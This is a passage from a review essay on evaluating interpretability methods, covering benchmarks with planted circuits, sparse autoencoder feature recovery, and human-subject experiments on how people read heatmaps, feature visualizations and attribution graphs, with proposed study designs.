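TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equal-frequency problem is solvable. The researchers credit its strict limit on the number of active features in each example, which allows fewer other solutions. With varied frequencies, TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other SAE types while explaining the same share of the variance, so comparing reconstruction alone would have missed the difference.

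The artificial data fit the theory behind SAEs exactly, because the features are independent directions that add up. Real features are often related, as "Paris" and "France" are, and some may not be directions. SAEs may therefore look better on this test than they would on real features, although packing 32 features into each dimension makes the test demanding.

### Are planted mechanisms too clean?

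The main objection to all these tests is that a planted mechanism is neater than one a network learns by itself. InterpBench's networks are tiny and each performs one task, whereas a language model performs thousands with the same weights. The Boolean network in which a cross-layer transcoder skipped a step had only 16 possible inputs.

The usual reply is that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. Yang and Kim make this argument for BAM, and Gupta and colleagues make it for InterpBench. Lindner and colleagues likewise regard compiled networks as a minimum test. On this view, passing only justifies testing the method further.

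This reply works only if the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the method. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks until the circuits were perfect. Small gradients could explain why basic EAP did badly, and a method that fails for this reason might work well on an ordinary language model. Exact patching's poor score on MIB's planted circuit raises the same doubt.

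Planting a mechanism can also remove the difficulties that a method most needs to handle. InterpBench's strict training penalises any effect from parts outside the circuit, so it discourages the backup parts that make GPT-2 hard to study. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched groups of heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the main ones 0.14. When they also held later parts at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the main name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60. A method that ignores backups could do well on InterpBench and still rank these heads in the wrong order.

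The objection is weaker against the SAE result. Those SAEs failed on data built to suit them, and their failure refutes the general claim that good reconstruction guarantees the right features, regardless of model size. It does not show how many features an SAE misses in a particular language model.

### What would carry over to a large model

Before a benchmark's results can carry over, its makers have to show with more than one kind of intervention that the network uses the planted mechanism. InterpBench's circuits pass when researchers replace activations with averages, but when they set activations to zero, parts outside the circuit also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are not entirely accurate, though zeroing is an unreliable test.

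The benchmark also needs networks that produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. For example, researchers could train one network to add by carrying and another to add by combining an approximate total with an exact final digit. If a method produces a carrying diagram for both, its diagrams have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that a network carries, even if the method scores well on the first network.

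Next, researchers should make the planted networks harder in steps, by adding backups, more tasks, shared neurons and more layers. If a method misses 10% of the true connections in the smallest network and 40% in a somewhat larger one, its score on the smallest is weak evidence of how well it works on a language model. Researchers have some reason to extrapolate if the error rate stays level as each difficulty is added.

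Finally, success on planted circuits should predict success on an unaltered large model, for instance at forecasting the effects of new interventions. MIB includes both kinds of result, and so far they hardly agree. Planting mechanisms in the large models themselves would be even better. Researchers already train hidden behaviours into such models for auditing games, but they don't know which circuits produce those behaviours.

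## What people infer from explanation figures

A method can find a planted mechanism and still produce a picture that people misread. Experiments on readers measure four outcomes. Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation or feel they understand it, and trust is how willing they are to rely on the model. Prediction is whether they can tell what the model, or one part of it, will do. Error detection is whether they notice when the model is wrong.

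These outcomes can conflict. A heatmap that persuades everyone to accept a model's answers raises trust, but if many of those answers are wrong, readers miss the errors. Satisfaction and trust can't be checked against a correct answer, so on their own they show little about whether a reader has learned anything true.

### Recognising what activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested 10 people in one experiment and 23 in another, using units from InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly.

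Some of these reference images were photographs, and others were synthetic, made by adjusting an image until the unit responded strongly. In the first experiment, participants were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50%, the rate for guessing, with no reference images. They were also more confident and almost four seconds faster with photographs.

The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. In theory, synthetic images should be more informative, because a photograph of a dog's eye usually includes the rest of the dog, which may have nothing to do with the activation. The test favoured photographs, since the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images.

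They also made the test as easy as they could by taking the new photographs from the extremes of the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much this matters. More than 1,900 online workers did the same task for 84 random units from each of nine vision models. In the easy version, they were right about 80% of the time when the reference images were photographs. For two of the models, the researchers then took the test images from the 99th percentile of activation, which is slightly less extreme, and kept the reference images the same. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with synthetic images. Units that were easy to interpret in the first version were not reliably easy in the second.

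The harder version would be unfair if moderately activating images differed in kind from the strongest ones. The researchers looked for a separate cluster of strong activations and found a single smooth distribution, which makes such a difference less likely but does not rule it out. Feature dashboards that show only top examples have the same weakness.

The 2023 study mainly tested whether larger models are easier to read. Its nine models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images. None was easier to read than InceptionV1, the oldest, and the newest designs were somewhat harder. But the study covered single units, so it doesn't show whether SAE features are easier to read in larger models. All nine models are also small by current standards.

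### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Recognising an activating image requires only an association. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) asked participants to predict the effect of an intervention on the input. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, each with a plain square covering a different part. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

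Five groups of 50 online workers took part. Four groups each saw one type of reference image: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. These groups were right 66–67% of the time. The fifth group saw no reference images and was right 60% of the time.

The pictures raised accuracy to 67%, about 7 points above the fifth group, so they prevented roughly one in six of the errors people would have made without them. Without the fifth group for comparison, the result would look like a 17-point gain over guessing. Always picking the copy whose main object is still visible, a rule that ignores the unit, scored 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the small gain.

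The squares were all the same size, and some may have covered the crucial detail poorly. Participants tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that readers don't necessarily gain causal knowledge from a picture made by a causal procedure.

### Judging a classifier's labels

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested how well 320 lay participants could detect a classifier's errors in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. Each participant saw photographs with the classifier's label and confidence score, and decided whether each label was right. Some participants saw photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and others saw photographs of dog breeds.

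Every group saw the confidence score, and one group saw only that. Two groups also saw heatmaps of the classifier, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with extremal perturbation, which searches for the region that best supports the label. Another group saw heatmaps from a separate network, used as a null model because it highlights the most eye-catching object regardless of the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

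| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet, correct decisions | Dog breeds, correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three types of heatmap were not significant. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar photographs than with the score alone. The classifier was wrong on about two-thirds of the images, and the researchers had slightly altered half of those to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was on the dogs.

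Heatmaps look better after leaving out the altered images and weighting the rest by how common they are in the collection. On ImageNet, people with heatmaps then answered correctly about 87–89% of the time, compared with 84.8% for those with only the score. But the 87–89% range includes people whose heatmaps did not depend on the classifier. A bright region may help just by drawing attention to the main object, so the gain is not evidence that people learned anything about the classifier.

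On the altered dog photographs, showing people either a heatmap or similar photographs tended to make them accept wrong labels. The heatmaps usually marked a broad area of the dog's body, which helps little in telling breeds apart. Nguyen and colleagues cite a similar result for text by Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answers whether or not the answers were right. This can look like progress, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a picture that leads people to accept all its answers gives them 90% accuracy without helping them find any errors.

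The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts on ImageNet. The five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68% of the time, and the six who saw similar photographs were right 77% of the time. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, but there is no sign that experts read heatmaps better.

Automatic scores were a poor guide to which heatmaps helped people. How well a heatmap covered the labelled object correlated weakly with whether people judged the label correctly, at most 0.22 and often close to zero. The plain gradient passes the weight-randomization test, but it was excluded from the main experiment because its heatmaps were too noisy for people to use in a pilot study.

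### Belief in wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

They tested Grad-CAM and three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of an image and shows that evidence in a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with parts of training photographs. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a reader's belief, which is the share of right predictions that people believed divided by the share of wrong predictions that they believed.

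| Explanation and images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

Even the best ratio is low. If a prediction has a 50% chance of being right, learning that a reader found ProtoPNet's explanation convincing should raise that only to about 58%.

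Kim and colleagues found that people who saw explanations had trouble telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. They conclude that explanations make people trust incorrect predictions, but their study does not show this because no group judged the predictions without explanations. The researchers left this group out because the class names were hidden, so it would have had no basis for judging.

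In the main task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of bird images, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. The heatmaps were therefore little or no help in finding the correct answer when the classifier was wrong, which is when people needed help.

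An explanation can also be faithful but too hard to read. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap shows the most evidence, so people could in principle read its prediction from the four pictures. But they identified it only 50.4% of the time on birds that BagNet classified correctly, and 30% of the time on birds it misclassified.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and for hiding the activation values that models like ProtoPNet use. These objections weaken *HIVE*'s results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree more than those for heatmaps.

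### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

In the experiments on labels, people knew what to look for because each prediction was either right or wrong. An auditor may have to find an unknown fault, such as a cancer model's reliance on a hospital's timestamp. Nguyen and colleagues cite a debugging experiment by Adebayo's group in which people relied heavily on the predicted labels rather than the heatmaps. Relying on labels can work when a model makes obvious mistakes, but it fails for the timestamp because the model may give the right answer on every X-ray the auditor sees.

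To test whether heatmaps reveal such a fault, researchers can plant one in a model without telling participants, then show half of them heatmaps from that model and the other half heatmaps from a sound one. The comparison group is essential because people asked to look for problems usually find some. If 60% of participants call the faulty model suspicious and 50% call the sound one suspicious, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Researchers should also vary how visible the cue is. Participants can easily name a highlighted timestamp, but if the cue is a slight blur across the whole background, a heatmap can highlight the right area without showing what is wrong with it.

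### Ratings of understanding and trust

Many papers simply ask people whether an explanation is clear. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) did this for SAE features in an image classifier, with 38 complete responses. Participants saw the ten images that most activate a feature and rated, from 1 to 5, how interpretable and consistent it seemed. They rated the SAE features much higher than the ordinary units of a similar network.

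The study also compared images with and without heatmaps marking the relevant part. No participant saw both versions of the same feature. Heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer features by about half a point on average. This makes sense because ten photographs that share only an upward curve are hard to interpret if the curve isn't marked.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers divided the participants into ten groups, so each picture had only about four ratings. One of their plots includes only features that scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Some of these probably scored low by chance and would have scored higher with new raters, even without heatmaps. The four features printed as examples are those with the largest gains, up to three points. Above all, participants never had to predict when a feature would be active, so the study measures satisfaction rather than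 understanding.

Participants in *HIVE* rated their own understanding at an average of 3.7 out of 5 before the task and 3.8 after it. The average fell to 3.5 when they learned their scores. They still preferred models with explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it, with the margin depending on how risky the application was.

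*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) compared a visualization with plain numbers. The 96 people in the control group saw only accuracy figures for models that recognise handwritten digits. Another 100 saw such figures and a map of the whole dataset that marked uncertain cases and showed some of the digits as examples. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust. The paper reports a significant difference in mistrust, but the p-value was 0.070, above the study's threshold of 0.05.

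People in the visualization group trusted a model more if its map showed fewer uncertain cases. Newen and colleagues take this as support for trust calibration, which means matching trust to how trustworthy a model is. But an overconfident model would also have few uncertain cases on its map. A stricter test would include such a model and check whether people trusted it less.

### Design choices that mislead or help

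Adding comparison images is the design choice with the strongest evidence of helping people. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw one strongly activating photograph were right 73% of the time. Those who saw nine strongly activating photographs and nine that barely activate the unit were right 91% of the time. Several participants said the weakly activating examples were important to their decisions. With synthetic images, adding more raised accuracy less, from about 65% to 72%.

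Comparison may also explain why similar training photographs helped on ImageNet. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, people could see that real lorikeets have different colours. With dog breeds, the photographs were too alike for comparison to help, and most participants did not know which differences mattered.

Choosing extreme examples seems to mislead readers more than choosing easily interpretable units does. Borowski and colleagues compared such units with randomly chosen ones and found no significant difference in accuracy, but the study was small and could have missed a modest difference.

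Labels may distract people from the picture. When Kim and colleagues added the true class names to their ImageNet task, accuracy on correct predictions fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. They suspect that the names led people to favour heatmaps that outlined the named object. With only 50 people in each study, however, drops this small could easily be due to chance.

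Most explanation figures leave out uncertainty, though there is little evidence on how best to show it. People detected errors on the altered dog photographs best when they were shown the confidence score alone. Nguyen and colleagues did not test anyone without the score, so they can't tell how much it helped. Newen and colleagues found that the coloured background of their uncertainty map confused people most, and they recommend fewer colours and clearer distinctions.

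The exact percentages in these experiments will not apply to current systems. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used a classifier that labeled only 73% of ImageNet images correctly. The findings about readers may last longer, because people will probably still learn from contrasts and accept plausible pictures when the models are better. But most participants were online workers with nothing at stake, and professionals who use these kinds of figures every day may read them differently.

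### Testing readers of dashboards and attribution graphs

None of these experiments asked people to make predictions from a language model's feature dashboard or attribution graph. The study of SAE sensitivity by Tian and colleagues came close. People found most passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, so someone who knew such a feature only from its examples could hardly have predicted which passages would activate it.

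*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) tested a different type of graph on eight experienced players of strategy games. Its arrows connect quantities in a game, such as the number of barracks and the number of soldiers, and describe how an AI player behaves rather than what it computes internally. Participants had to predict what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers were right with the graph, compared with four of eight without it, although in that condition participants could look at earlier moments of the game and importance scores for each quantity.

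The result is promising but weak, because four errors by four different people would all fall in the same condition one time in eight even if the graph made no difference. Zhang and colleagues present the study as exploratory. The study also shows that arrows need explaining. Two negative arrows pointed in opposite directions between two types of soldier, and one player at first saw this as a contradiction. The arrows meant that producing more of one type left less for the other.

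A useful experiment on dashboards would ask readers which of two texts activates a feature more. The texts should span the feature's full range of activation and include near misses, such as a passage about watermelons that does not activate a feature labeled "watermelon". One group would see the full dashboard, another only the label, a third only the examples, and a fourth the examples together with near misses. A control group would see the dashboard of a different feature on a similar topic.

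To test what readers infer from an attribution graph, researchers could ask them to predict what the model will answer after one group of features is suppressed. Some readers would see the real graph, some only the prompt and the original answer, and some a graph with the same boxes but shuffled arrows. If readers predicted as well with shuffled arrows as with the real graph, they would be relying on the labels in the boxes. Researchers should run the interventions on the original model, not the replacement model.

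Such experiments need about 740 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 67%, the size of the gain in the experiment with covered images. They need more if each person answers many questions. Researchers should also record how confident people are, because a graph that makes readers more confident but no more accurate is worse than no graph.
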